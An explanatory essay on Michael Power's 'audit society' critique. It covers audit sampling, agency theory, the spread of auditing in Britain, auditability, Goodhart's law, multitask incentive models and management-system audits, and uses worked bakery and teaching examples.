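# Audits as rituals of verification: the audit society critique and its application to AI

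## Audits and the argument against their spread

In an audit, someone other than the responsible party compares evidence with a standard and reports a conclusion to people who cannot check for themselves. The best-known kind is the financial audit, in which an accounting firm examines a company's annual accounts on behalf of its shareholders. During the 1980s and 1990s the practice, or at least the word, spread in Britain to hospitals, universities, police forces and charities. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics (LSE) and a former financial auditor, argued that much of this new checking reassured people without showing how well the audited organizations performed. He called the result the "audit society", in which checking reaches most organized work and submitting to an audit is itself a source of legitimacy. Governments and companies have since begun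 to audit artificial intelligence systems, so his argument is now relevant to a technology he was not writing about.

### What an audit does

Suppose a wholesale bakery has two hundred shareholders, none of whom works there. Its managers report sales of £40 million for the year and a profit of £2 million. The shareholders are the principal, the party that depends on the result. The company, through its managers, is the auditee, and an accounting firm is the auditor. The standard is a body of accounting rules, under which, for example, a sale counts in the year the bakery ships the bread, not the year the customer orders it.

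The bakery issued 20,000 invoices, averaging £2,000 each, and nobody will check them all. The auditor picks a hundred at random and traces each one from the sales ledger to the invoice, then to the signed delivery note and the money arriving at the bank. This chain of records, which links a reported figure to the events behind it, is called the audit trail. She also sets a threshold of materiality, the size of error that would change a reasonable shareholder's decision. A common rule of thumb is 5% of profit, here £100,000. Errors totalling less than that do not change her conclusion.

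If the managers had invented 1% of the invoices, that would be 200 fakes worth £400,000, four times the threshold. A random sample of a hundred would miss them all about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). If there were only 50 fakes, worth exactly £100,000, the sample would miss them all about 78% of the time, and the auditor would have to pull nearly 1,200 invoices for a 95% chance of including at least one. She would then still have to recognise it as a fake. Real auditors use their judgement about where to look instead of depending on a random sample. They check the largest invoices, write to customers, compare this year's margins with last year's, and test whether the bakery's own controls would stop a false invoice.

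At the end the auditor signs an opinion on the accounts, in Britain usually that they give a "true and fair view". The opinion does not cover whether the bakery is well run or its bread is good. It carries a level of assurance, meaning how confident it is meant to make its readers. A financial audit is meant to give "reasonable assurance", which is high but short of a guarantee. If the auditor finds a material error that the managers refuse to correct, she gives a qualified or adverse opinion. If she could not get the evidence she needed, she may decline to give an opinion.

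*Public audit systems* (Troupin, Put and colleagues, 2010) reviews the literature on government auditing and describes the common view of audit roughly as follows. The auditor collects facts, compares them with norms, and issues a statement, leaving someone else to act on it. A parliament, for example, receives the report on the government's accounts and decides whether to approve them.

Inspection differs from auditing because an inspector looks at the thing itself, such as a bakery's ovens and flour store, and often has the power to order a change or close the place. An evaluator judges whether an activity achieved its purpose, and sometimes whether the purpose was worthwhile, so an evaluation may start without an agreed standard. In certification, a body grants a mark to a product or management system that meets a standard. The certifier often commissions an audit first, but the certificate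 remains valid for a period and reaches people who never see the audit report.

In practice these categories overlap. Government auditors now carry out performance audits, which cover the economy, efficiency and effectiveness of public programmes, and a judgement of effectiveness is hard to distinguish from an evaluation. Some writers whom Troupin and colleagues discuss go further and argue that nobody can apply a standard without interpreting it, so each case also tests the standard. If a shop may return unsold loaves, for example, the bakery's auditor has to interpret the standard to decide whether the bakery has made a sale when the van leaves.

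### Why anyone pays for one

The usual economic case for auditing comes from agency theory, which studies what happens when one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal) who cannot watch. In *There is no such thing as audit society* (2007), the sharpest reply to Power, the accounting historian Josephine Maltby credits this account of auditing to a 1983 article by the accounting researchers Ross Watts and Jerold Zimmerman.

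In this argument, the bakery's managers know its true profit and outside investors do not. An investor cannot tell honest managers from dishonest ones, so she offers less for the shares to allow for the chance that she is being cheated. Shares that would fetch £20 million with reliable accounts might fetch only £16 million without them. Honest managers who want to raise money bear that discount. If a £100,000 audit would remove most of it, they want the audit as much as the investor does and will ask for one even if no law requires it. Consistent with this, Watts and Zimmerman found auditing in merchant guilds from the fourteenth century onwards, and later in joint-stock companies.

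The argument assumes that the auditor can find a serious misstatement and is willing to report it, even against the wishes of managers who in practice have a large say in her appointment and fee. It also assumes that investors can tell a good auditor from a bad one. Without these conditions, the £100,000 pays for a signature that gives investors no assurance about the accounts.

Power worried about what happens when governments carry this model into places where people had worked together on other terms. An audit makes whoever commissions it a principal and whoever undergoes it an agent under suspicion. The *Independent* published his article *Besieged by number-crunchers* in 1994, on the day his first pamphlet on the subject came out. In the article's parable, four people loading trucks worry so much that one of them will slack that they hire a fifth to watch. He thought the suspicion could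 also reinforce itself, since a teacher under heavy audit learns to fool the system and so justifies the distrust.

Maltby doubts that auditing always begins in distrust. In the cotton companies of mid-nineteenth-century Oldham, where each shareholder had one vote, shareholders served as amateur auditors and local newspapers printed the accounts. By the end of the century, large investors had bought out the small ones, and they preferred financial controls and inside knowledge to audits. Her history is a good counterexample to the idea that auditors and the people they audit must be strangers and opponents. It also fits agency theory fairly well, since owners with inside knowledge have less reason to pay for an audit.

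### How auditing spread in Britain

Power conceded that the "audit explosion" was hard to quantify, but he offered some indicators. In the early 1980s the British government set up the National Audit Office for central government and the Audit Commission for local government. Both steadily began auditing more bodies, including the police, the probation service and the forensic science service. Charities came under much tighter rules from 1992, and medical and teaching institutions were to follow.

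Power traced the growth of auditing to three pressures. One was new public management, a doctrine of the 1980s that government should run more like business. Troupin and colleagues describe how it expanded auditing. Reformers broke large ministries into smaller units under managers with more freedom. Ministers no longer controlled those managers through detailed rules, so they needed to hold them to account afterwards, preferably against numerical targets. Governments brought in internal auditors to do this. Because governments now managed by results and not by spending alone, public auditors began to report on performance as well as on money and legality. Governments also handed part of the checking to private firms. Power argued that auditing outputs such as exam results or the number of patients treated let ministers keep central control while delegating responsibility.

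Reformers also demanded accountability, claiming to speak for taxpayers and consumers against professions that regulated themselves. Power found it ironic that politicians were using accountants to tighten control over doctors and the police, since opinion polls showed that the public distrusted politicians and accountants far more.

The remaining pressure was quality assurance. The British Standards Institution promoted BS5750, a standard under which an organization documents its procedures for maintaining quality and an outsider checks that it follows them. The standard began in business and spread to universities and even schools.

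Accounts differ on why audits spread. The political scientist Vernon Bogdanor, reviewing Power's book in *In checking, we trust* (Times Higher Education, 1997), lists new public management, fiscal restraint and the neo-liberal wish for a smaller public sector. The newspaper article adds anxiety about environmental, medical and financial risk. It also reports that a tenth of all British graduates in the 1980s went into accountancy, and that many later took their faith in auditing into other careers. Tight budgets and public distrust explain why ministers wanted more control, but they could have had it through more inspectors or stricter rules. The large supply of people trained in auditing helps to explain why they chose audits.

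In 1994, the think tank Demos published the pamphlet *The Audit Explosion*, and Power contributed a chapter called "The Audit Society" to an academic collection. His book of the same name came out in 1997. In the second edition, Power (1999) argues that the new demands on audits fit poorly with what auditors can do, and that audits impose their own values on the organizations being audited. Auditors read the book too. LSE's *Reforming auditing and risk management to improve governance* quotes Jeremy Lonsdale, a director at the National Audit Office, who recalled that several of the book's ideas shaped the agenda when his office discussed central government audit with the Treasury.

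Historians and political scientists have disputed both where the new audits came from and how far they spread. Power treats the company audit as the template that government borrowed. Maltby points out that public auditing is at least as old as company auditing, since a treatise from the late 1170s describes the English Exchequer's audit procedure. In nineteenth-century towns, auditors elected by ratepayers, district auditors appointed by the government, and professional accountants competed for audit work for decades. When the towns' municipal corporations disappeared in 1974, professional accountants audited two-thirds of them. The profession had therefore been moving into the public sector for more than a century before the term "new public management" existed. Public auditing may still have grown rapidly in the 1980s, but it seems unlikely that government suddenly adopted it from the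 private sector.

Maltby cites a comparison of public management in eight countries by Christopher Hood and colleagues (2004), who found that the role of audit had not grown dramatically and had if anything declined. They called the audit explosion thesis "a textbook case of selection on the dependent variable", meaning that its supporters had looked only at places where auditing had already expanded. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) lists three weaknesses that critics had found in the thesis: the focus on Britain, the selective sampling, and the lack of any mechanism to explain why the effects persist. Power responds with a model of how audit trails form inside organizations. Such a model can provide the missing mechanism but not evidence from other countries, so the safest reading is that the explosion was a British event of the 1980s and 1990s with an uncertain reach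 beyond Britain.

### The critique in five premises

Power's argument runs through several texts and changes its emphasis between them. It comes down to five claims.

1. What an outsider can check takes the place of what matters. Auditors need evidence, countable outputs supply it most easily, and people in the organization turn their effort towards whatever the auditors count. Value-for-money audits, in Power's example, give more weight to economy and efficiency than to effectiveness, which is ambiguous and varies from place to place.
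2. Auditors check an organization's system for monitoring itself, and not the work that the system monitors. Power calls this the control of control. At the bakery it would mean reading the procedure for logging oven temperatures and never opening an oven.
3. The report comforts its readers whatever the auditors could have detected. The bare fact that an audit took place calms managers, regulators and the public, which is why Power speaks of rituals of verification.
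4. An audit either leaves the work untouched or distorts it. Staff may keep the audit's paperwork apart from what they really do, which is decoupling, or the audit's values and measures may take the work over, which is colonization.
5. When audits fail, the response is more auditing. After the collapse of the bank BCCI and of Robert Maxwell's business empire in the early 1990s, Power observed, few people questioned the role of audit itself and the common response was to call for more of it.

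Some of these claims can be true without the others. Auditors may do exactly what Power describes without causing harm, if testing a control system is the cheapest honest way to learn about the work. If the failed audits were poor examples of a useful practice, a public that had learned from a scandal would also be likely to want more auditing. A critic can count the claim about decoupling and colonization as confirmed both when an audit changes nothing and when it changes a great deal, so only an audit that improves the work counts against it. Troupin and colleagues report that several studies of performance audits found the recommendations were carried out, but the studies have too many limitations to support a verdict on public auditing as a whole.

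None of the five is a case for abolishing audits, and Power did not make one. In the newspaper article he wrote that audits, "often very demanding ones", are needed, because without strict outside oversight both business and the public sector tend towards fraud and waste. His complaint was that Britain had stretched a narrow conception of audit too far and let it displace other forms of accountability. He contrasted two styles of control. In one, outsiders hold people to account formally and from a distance, using standard procedures and simplified figures. The other is local, public and face to face, and leaves room for personal judgement and for qualities that nobody has put into numbers. A hospital uses the first style when it sends waiting times to a ministry, and the second when surgeons review last month's deaths together and then answer questions from patients' families. Power wanted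 a better balance between the two. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2021) repeated that accounting and auditing do not inherently subvert an organization's values and may even enhance them.

Maltby does not believe Power is this moderate. From the 1994 chapter, which is bleaker than the newspaper article, she concludes that he dislikes accountability as well as audits, and that the whole literature of complaint from doctors, academics and civil servants is "a stifled chorus of fury at being made accountable". This is unfair to Power's stated position, and the article had already protested that anyone who questions audits gets cast as a defender of secretive privileges. Her stronger point is that Power overlooks the employees and creditors of a failing company, who could have cut their losses if its auditors had warned them. They have an interest in audits that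 work better, and Power's preferred style of control would do little for them. Two hundred scattered shareholders cannot hold a bakery to account face to face, and the economic case for an auditor started from that problem.

### The quarrel over the word

In the newspaper article, Power counts environmental audits, teaching audits, stress audits and democracy audits among the evidence for his audit explosion, but it is not obvious that these have anything in common besides the name. Humphrey and Owen (2000) reviewed the book in *Debating the 'Power' of Audit*, which is critical but broadly constructive. Their main points of dispute included the definition of audit, the meaning of auditability (the property of leaving evidence that an outsider can check) and the relation between audit and performance measurement. They also disputed the causes Power gives, and ended by considering how auditing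 might play a more positive role than he generally allows.

Maltby ridicules Power for declining to define audit in the opening of his 1994 chapter, where he argues that what audit practices really are matters less than how people take up and use the idea. She replies that the audit society must then include the personal trainer who sells an "audit" of your muscles, and the Scottish schoolchildren whose project is a health audit of their own snacks and lunches. Her serious complaint is that if the name alone makes something an audit, each new use of the name counts as evidence for Power's thesis, and a finding about one practice seems to hold for all the others. She also points out an inconsistency in his account. Power treats the financial audit as the model for the rest and describes financial auditors as promoters of the systems audit, but a page later he says they resist the checklists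 on which systems audits depend, because checklists cramp their judgement.

The link with performance measurement matters because some of the most quoted examples are on the border between it and auditing. Times Higher Education's reviewer singles out one of these, the research assessment exercise, in which British panels graded university departments on their research. The exercise rewarded articles in prestigious journals over books and gave no official value to editing or organizing conferences. This is good evidence that measures can distort work. But the panels were judging how good the research was, which is closer to evaluation than to checking a claim against a standard, and it is not obvious that we can learn anything about audits of accounts from the damage.

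Power replies that auditing itself is vague. He says it has "a special versatility" because an organization gains legitimacy from being audited, whatever the auditors do in practice. In his view, a word with a more precise meaning could not have spread from company accounts to stress and democracy. The sociology of professions offers independent support. Troupin and colleagues draw on Andrew Abbott, who argued in 1988 that professions expand into new areas through abstraction, and that one form of abstraction is loss of content. The medical model of diagnosis and treatment, for example, can apply to almost any problem because it retains so little medical content. On this account, one would expect a successful profession to spread an idea of audit that has little content.

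The reply works for part of the thesis. It explains why the word "audit" spread and why an organization might want an audit just to have had one, and the muscle audit is a fair example of both. It doesn't support the claims about how audits affect the work being audited or what auditors could detect. Those depend on who checks what evidence, against which standard, and with what power to look further, which differ between a set of accounts, a hospital ward and a piece of software. Each practice therefore has to be studied separately to test those claims.

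## Auditability: reshaping work so that it can be checked

Power's first claim was that what an outsider can check replaces what matters. The bakery's auditor had an easy start, because selling bread leaves invoices, delivery notes and bank receipts whether or not anyone plans an audit. Teaching a child to argue, or looking after a frail widower, leaves very few such records. Before an auditor can check work like that, someone has to decide what would count as evidence of it and get the staff to produce that evidence. Power calls the property this gives the work auditability, the subject of his article *Making Things Auditable* (1996). He later summed up the idea by saying that organizations and the people in them change to be ready for the audit, so auditors do not simply check a performance that was already there.

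### From a value to a checked record

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (2000), in *The Tyranny of Transparency*, retells a case from the organization theorist Haridimos Tsoukas. In 1993 new regulations required British local authorities to publish 152 indicators of their output, to make their performance visible and so give them a reason to improve. One indicator, on helping elderly people with their meals, was the number of home helps, the council workers who bring food to people's houses.

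The value behind this indicator is something like "old people living at home should be well looked after". No department can work to that, so the council turns it into an objective, which is to help them with meals. The objective leaves out company and conversation, though a sensible manager might still keep them in mind. The indicator loses more of the original value because it counts only delivered meals. Some elderly people would rather have a deep freeze and a microwave, but a council that bought them these appliances would get no credit for it. It could improve its score only by delivering more meals, even though these people would prefer the appliances.

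Then somebody has to keep a record, such as a staffing return, which counts a patient home help and a hurried one equally. Finally, an auditor compares the return with the payroll and confirms that the council employs the 210 home helps it claims. She can make the figure more reliable by removing mistakes and made-up entries from the return. She cannot make it more relevant, because she cannot restore details lost before the audit, such as the microwave or the conversation.

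Teaching follows the same path, from a good education to basic skills, then to a test score, a marked paper and a check on the marking. It is the opening example in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), an economic study of workers who have several duties, only some of which their employer can measure. The paper reports that critics of paying teachers by test results feared teachers would stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good speaking and writing in order to drill whatever was on the test. It also mentions a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, whom the authorities caught in 1989 passing test answers to her geography classes to improve her own rating. An auditor might catch that teacher because her pupils' scores are false, but checking scores won't expose a colleague who drops class discussion to drill test questions all year, because those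 scores are genuine.

Losing information is not a fault in itself. Strathern points out that anthropologists also lose information when they translate what people say about themselves into terms like "social structure", which reveal some truths and conceal others. The bakery's shareholders don't learn how the bread tastes, but they don't mind because they wanted to know about the profit. Power's premise also requires that people with authority over the work treat the checked figure as if it were the value, and that the staff respond. Strathern thinks the councils responded by aiming for high scores, and in her words "the language of indicators takes over the language of service". Much the same risk arises when New York City's audits of hiring software express fairness as a ratio of selection rates.

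She adds that hardly anyone is fooled. Academics accept that they should be accountable but regard the indicators as artificial, and "everyone knows" that an audit partly tests how auditable their work is. This is a fair objection to the more conspiratorial versions of the critique. But it doesn't help the council much, because a leader who privately thinks the home-help figure is absurd still has to publish it and still looks bad if it falls.

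### Value for money and research grades

Power's example of this bias was value-for-money audit, in which economy (buying inputs cheaply) and efficiency (getting more output from them) tend to outweigh effectiveness (achieving the purpose).

Suppose a council spends £600,000 on 40,000 hours of home help, and the helpers deliver 60,000 meals. That is £15 an hour and £10 a meal. The next year, the same money and hours produce 75,000 meals, at £8 each. An auditor can confirm these figures from payroll and delivery records, and can report a 20% fall in the cost of a meal. The average time per meal has also fallen, from 40 minutes to 32. Whether that matters depends on what the helpers used to do in the other eight minutes. To judge effectiveness, the auditor would have to find out whether clients eat better or stay healthier than they would without the service, and their health also depends on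 their families, their appetites and the weather.

So auditors can be drawn towards economy and efficiency without acting in bad faith. Evidence on cost is already in the files, while evidence on effect has to be gathered through surveys, follow-up visits or a comparison with people who got no help. This makes Power's claim plausible but also limits it, because the bias depends on what evidence costs. An audit office with the money and staff for a good survey can remove much of the bias.

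The research assessment exercises are a harder case for him, because panels of specialists judged the work itself, and they are much less likely to miss good work than a clerk counting articles. In 1996, as Strathern describes it, the panels assessed the quality of selected publications from each department, its number of graduate students, its success in winning research funds and how convincing its research policy sounded. The university gained or lost money according to the result.

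In Strathern's account, the panels could not see the experience a department had built up in its people, the common purposes its members shared outside their publications, or the passing on of knowledge from older scholars to younger ones. Research creativity may take several generations of scholars to show, but the exercise took place every four years. In 1996 a magazine for university managers wrote, with approval, that surviving the exercise had meant "adapting institutional policy to maximise achievement under the Exercise". This is good evidence that the exercise changed what universities did. Strathern's account doesn't settle whether British research got worse as a result, since the losses she lists are by their nature hard to demonstrate. More recently, Shehata has made a similar complaint in *When university metrics backfire* about the newer frameworks for research and teaching and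 the national survey of students, while accepting that such frameworks matter.

### Ten hours of work

An indicator can rise while the work gets worse, as an invented example shows. A teacher divides ten hours between work that leaves a record, such as preparing pupils for a test, and work that leaves none, such as talking through their ideas. She spends c hours on recorded work and u hours on unrecorded work. The value of her teaching is √(cu), but an outsider sees only c.

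| Recorded hours (c) | Unrecorded hours (u) | Change in the indicator | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | none | 5.0 |
| 6 | 4 | +20% | 4.9 |
| 7 | 3 | +40% | 4.6 |
| 8 | 2 | +60% | 4.0 |
| 9 | 1 | +80% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0 | +100% | 0 |

If pressure to score well moves her from five hours on each task to nine and one, the indicator rises by 80% and the value falls from 5 to 3. Each hour moved does more harm than the one before: the first lowers the value by only 2%, while the last takes it to zero. A school that tried gentle pressure for a year could therefore truthfully report no noticeable damage, and then make the mistake of doubling the pressure.

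The result depends above all on fixing the total at ten hours, so that every extra recorded hour replaces an unrecorded one. If the pressure also made her work longer, the damage would shrink. With nine recorded hours, she needs about 2.8 unrecorded hours to keep the value at 5, so working just under twelve hours in total would prevent any loss. The result also depends on the square root, which links drilling and discussion so that either is worthless without the other. If the value were simply c plus u, it would stay at ten however she divided the ten hours. Lastly, the example starts from an even split, which is the best possible division, so any move away from it lowers the value.

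Holmstrom and Milgrom generalize this. In their model, an employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α times measured performance, and the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task. In the simplest version, how tired she gets depends only on her total effort, so an hour of one task is as tiring as an hour of another. If α is above zero, only time spent on the measured task increases her pay, so she puts all her effort into that task. If the job is worthless to the employer when she neglects the unmeasured task entirely, the employer should set α to zero and pay only a fixed wage, even if the worker doesn't mind risk and the measure is decent.

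The example for this proof is a builder remodelling a house. Homeowners seldom write a penalty for finishing late into the contract, although it would be easy to include and delays are common and miserable. The proposed explanation is that courtesy, helpful advice and attention to detail are hard to measure, and a builder rushing to meet a deadline would skimp on them. Such penalties are common in commercial construction, where the work is more standard and the client can specify and monitor its quality.

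The fixed wage works only because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people are content to work up to some limit without a bonus, and that within this limit they will divide their time as the employer asks. Power would like this assumption. If the teacher would do nothing unless she was paid by results, a fixed wage would buy nothing, so the result doesn't help in a school where that goodwill has gone.

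A less extreme version lets the two tasks affect each other's cost in other ways. The best bonus rate for the measured task is then

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

divided by a term that grows with the noise in the measure and with the worker's dislike of risk. Here B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task is worth to the employer. C₁₂ is how much harder extra work on one task makes the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes tiring in its own right. When the tasks compete for the same energy, C₁₂ is positive, and the bonus should be lower the more the unmeasured task is worth. When one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be higher. A teacher who marks a stack of practice tests, for instance, may learn from them exactly what her class needs to discuss.

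An employer can also avoid the problem by changing the job. If one teacher takes basic skills and another takes discussion, a bonus for basic skills no longer draws effort away from discussion. Another remedy is to inspect quality carefully, as firms that pay factory workers by the piece often do. Where neither remedy is available, the theory predicts weak incentives, and Holmstrom and Milgrom find some real cases that fit. Chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus on sales or profit. On this theory, the companies withheld bonuses so that managers would not run down hard-to-measure assets to raise this month's sales, though the pattern could have other causes.

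For audits, α stands for whatever depends on the result, such as money, a place in a published table, or a manager's job. If nothing depends on it, staff in the model have no reason to shift their effort, however crude the indicator. This supports a narrower version of Power's first premise: checking what can be checked does damage when the stakes are high, the uncheckable work is essential, and it competes with checkable work for the same hours.

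### Goodhart's law

This idea is usually known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy. Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* gives his original wording, that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The most often quoted version comes from Strathern (1997), in *Audit in the British University system*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

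The ten-hour example shows how that can happen. Before there is a target, one teacher works ten hours and another works six, and both split their time evenly between recorded and unrecorded work. The first records five hours and produces a value of 5, and the second records three hours and produces a value of 3, so recorded hours are an excellent measure of how good they are. When the school sets a target, the first teacher moves to nine recorded hours and one unrecorded, while the second changes nothing. The first now looks three times as good as the second on the indicator, but each produces a value of 3.

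In Strathern's own example, a measure can become less informative without anyone neglecting anything. The more universities and students expect an upper second-class degree (a "2.1") as the normal result, the less can be learned from it about an individual student. This might happen because students worked harder, learned more and nearly all reached the standard. The degree would then be a fairly good sign that the target had succeeded, even though it would be a poor way to tell students apart.

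Goodhart's law describes a loss of information when an indicator becomes a target, though people often quote it as proof that targets damage the work. The indicator can become less informative while the work improves, deteriorates or stays the same. To find out which has happened, one has to look at the unrecorded part of the work, or at some result that nobody has turned into a target. The law also describes a tendency that holds only under certain conditions, as the multitask model shows. Making an indicator a target does no harm if people can raise it only by doing the valuable work.

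### How keeping records creates a taste for them

Holmstrom and Milgrom explain the distortion by what people stand to gain. In his 2021 article, Power adds that keeping records gradually changes what people want. This is the mechanism his critics had found missing, and he intends it to explain why auditing kept growing despite so much criticism.

Power divides the making of an audit trail into two steps. Staff first record what they do as "primary traces", short, standardized entries such as a tick on a checklist or a line in a daybook. Someone then adds these up into an account of the whole organization's performance, which may be used in a ranking. Power says scholars have studied the accounts and rankings at length but have mostly ignored the primary traces, which he thinks drive the process.

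Power describes two forces that act on a person who makes records of her own work. Push is her resistance to a crude description of that work, and pull is the attraction of seeing her performance recorded as a fact that others recognize. In the first of his three stages, push is stronger. People comply because they must, and they say openly that the figures are artificial. With repetition the records become routine and take up more of the day, and in the second stage critics try to improve the figures rather than abolish them. By the third stage, people produce records out of habit, have largely stopped questioning them, and extend the practice to areas that no regulator has asked about. Power asks his academic readers to consider their own feelings about citation counts, which they regard as crude but still enjoy.

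He illustrates the stages with a story he calls "stylized but not entirely fictional". A company's chief executive emails a university researcher to say that her work helped him change how he manages. She is pleased but thinks little more of it. Later, her university has to report on the effects of its research outside academia, and her dean presses her to write a case study with the email as evidence. She thinks the exercise is crude, but the university's new "chief impact officer" helps her. The case study gets the top score, the dean congratulates her and receives a bonus, and colleagues start asking her for advice. Eventually she seeks such emails from the people who use her research and edits them so that an inspector could follow the evidence.

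This account of how a sceptic becomes an enthusiast is shrewd, but it is weak evidence because rewards could also explain everything the researcher does. She gains status and the dean gains money, so an economist would expect both of them to collect more emails even if their tastes hadn't changed. One way to test the two explanations would be to abolish the reporting requirement and see whether she keeps collecting. Power predicts that she would at least keep the general habit. He argues that even if a particular scheme fails or disappears, people will still expect any new value to need records and a summary figure.

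He expects the process to be weaker where records have little connection with existing work. When banks have to demonstrate a "good culture", for example, staff resist or tick the boxes without doing what the ticks describe. Pilots, by contrast, rarely resist changes to their checklists, because pilots usually design them and each tick helps to fly the aircraft as well as leaving a record. Where records are made only occasionally, the process may never get beyond the first stage. Fear of blame speeds the process up. After Enron and WorldCom collapsed, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on company accounts and controls, and companies and their advisers documented their internal controls in far more detail than the rules required. Fear of being in court without the documents was enough to make them do this, whether or not they had come to value the paperwork.

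### Records that help a neglected value

The discussion so far has mostly covered the harm that records do, but Power's model also explains how they can do good. It is easy to praise a value such as fairness or sustainability and then forget it. Once an organization keeps records about it, managers can see it, act on it and use figures to argue about it. Power cites the accounting scholar Anthony Hopwood's observation that the cost of patient care was only a concept promoted by health economists until accounting turned it into a fact that hospitals worked with. Power therefore recommends weighing the risks of accounting for a value against the benefits.

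The ten-hour example can also run in this direction. If the teacher starts with one recorded hour and nine unrecorded ones, the value of her work is 3. Pressure that moves her to five and five raises it to 5. The indicator and the pressure are the same as before, and the only difference is that she had been neglecting the recorded work. So predicting whether a new record will help or harm requires knowing what people were neglecting before it was introduced. Critics of audit tend to compare the audited organization with one that already had a good balance of recorded and unrecorded work, while reformers tend to assume that the balance was terrible.

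Strathern's 1997 article discusses the campaigner Emily Davies, who said Victorian society had brought girls up to be "mere elegant triflers". When Davies founded Girton College for women at Cambridge, she insisted that its students take all the examinations that the men took. Strathern suggests calling this an opportunity to be examined. An examination result was a crude record of a woman's education, open to all the objections above, but it was harder to dismiss because it was the same record that men had.

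However, a record does not guarantee standing. Power contrasts the risk managers and compliance officers who gained influence after Sarbanes-Oxley with the diversity officer whose work may amount to one half-day training session a year. The only traces of her work may be attendance certificates. An organization can file those, pass any check on them and go on as before. Her colleagues can safely ignore this record, unlike the one Davies chose, which Cambridge already took seriously.

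### Measurement without auditors

Bowerman and colleagues (2000) raised the more basic objection that the real growth in Britain had been in performance measurement, much of which was never audited. If they are right, Power blamed the wrong practice, since ministers would have wanted numerical targets whether or not anyone audited the results.

The ten-hour example supports their view, since it has no auditor. The teacher shifts her time because something depends on the recorded hours, no matter who checks them. But if nobody checks, she can keep working five and five and report nine. That is dishonest and makes the figure useless to everyone who relies on it, but her pupils still get teaching worth 5. Stricter checking of a bad indicator can therefore make the work worse, because an auditor who stops the lie while leaving the pressure and the indicator unchanged may push her into actually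 working nine and one.

Power responds in the 2021 article by widening the thesis. He now says that "audit society" refers "imprecisely" to the growth of new forms of accounting and performance measurement. He thinks this growth happens because organizations build control systems and reporting structures so that outsiders can observe, inspect and evaluate them. An organization that keeps its figures in checkable form, with documents supporting each one, has already reshaped itself, even if it is never audited.

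This concedes a lot, because the word "audit" no longer identifies the cause of the harm, but it also makes the dispute something a researcher could investigate. If a council keeps files that would let an outsider trace each of its 152 published indicators back to its source, in case anybody asks, Power would be right that the prospect of a check had shaped the measurement. If the council has only estimates that an official put together the week before publication, Bowerman and colleagues have the better description. The practical advice differs too. Where measurement does the damage, removing the auditors will achieve little, and the council needs a better indicator for meals or needs to let less depend on the one it has.

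Computers have since blurred the distinction further. Power (2022), in *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?*, asks whether his thesis needs adapting to digitization, now that the boundaries between accounting, security and surveillance are becoming less clear. In 1993 a home help who had to account for her visits needed to write them down. A phone that logs her location records them without taking any of her time, whether or not anyone plans to audit her. The log shows that she spent 32 minutes at the house but contains nothing about the meal.

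## Control of control: auditing the management system instead of the work

An auditor checking on the meal could go along on some of the home help's visits and watch. Or she could stay in the council's offices and ask who reviews the phone logs, what happens when a visit is too short, and whether anyone records what was done about it. Power's second premise, the control of control, is that auditors increasingly examine the management system in this way instead of observing the work.

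### How a systems audit works

Suppose the bakery sells to a supermarket chain that wants assurance about the bread. The managers set an objective, such as fewer than one loaf in a thousand being returned as underbaked. They write a procedure under which the oven operator measures the temperature at the centre of one loaf per batch, records it, and scraps any batch below 94°C. A supervisor reviews the sheets every week. Twice a year someone from another department audits the baking line, and once a year the directors look at the returns and complaints and decide what to change. Writers of standards call this cycle "plan, do, check, act".

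An outside auditor then checks that the cycle exists and runs. She first reads the documents to check that they cover everything in the standard. On a later visit, she interviews the operator, picks some temperature sheets and traces the low readings to the scrap records. If the operator doesn't follow the procedure, or the procedure doesn't meet the standard, she reports a "nonconformity", which the bakery has to correct. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a shorter visit each year in between.

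Suppose the sheet for 3 March shows a reading of 88°C. If the operator scrapped the batch and the supervisor traced the fault to a worn door seal, the auditor has good evidence that the system works. If the sheet shows only the reading, she has found a nonconformity. A bad batch can therefore count in the bakery's favour. That is reasonable, since every bakery has bad batches and the supermarket wants to know what happens to them. But the auditor depends on the operator having put the probe into the loaf, because a sheet with 95°C on every line looks excellent even if he measured nothing.

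If she picks 60 days at random and finds a complete sheet for each, she can be about 95% confident that sheets are missing or incomplete on fewer than 5% of days (0.95 to the power of 60 is just under 5%). She would have to measure some of the bread to estimate how many loaves are underbaked.

### Why auditors moved towards systems

The main reason was cost, and financial auditors have a formula for it:

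audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the accounts contain a material error and the auditor misses it. Inherent risk is the chance that such an error arises, control risk is the chance that the company's own controls fail to stop it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests then miss it. If the auditor wants to keep audit risk at 5% and cautiously sets inherent risk at 100%, how much she has to check depends on how far she trusts the controls.

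The bakery's auditor had to sample nearly 1,200 invoices for a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the 50 fakes among 20,000. The table shows how that number falls as she relies more on the bakery's controls, assuming she recognises any fake she draws.

| Control risk | Detection risk she can accept | Invoices to check |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 1,197 |
| 50% | 10% | 920 |
| 20% | 25% | 554 |
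| 10% | 50% | 277 |

If the auditor can satisfy herself that the controls would stop four out of five such frauds, she can check over 600 fewer invoices. Testing the controls might take a few days, so everyone gains, including the shareholders who pay for the audit. On this view, control of control is ordinary good practice.

The saving depends on the estimate of control risk, which is a judgement. If the managers made the fake invoices themselves and can override the controls, control risk is actually 100%, and an auditor who checked only 554 invoices has a 25% chance of missing the fraud, five times what she intended. Controls are least reliable against the managers who run them, and the shareholders wanted an auditor to check on those managers.

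Complexity also pushed auditors toward checking the management system. Outsiders cannot redo a bank's millions of transactions or repeat a chemical plant's year of production, and the staff usually understand the process far better than they do. A systems audit can also support a conclusion about the future, which a test of the product cannot easily do. Cutting open a hundred loaves shows how a bakery did on Tuesday, but a working procedure for catching bad batches gives some reason to expect decent bread next month.

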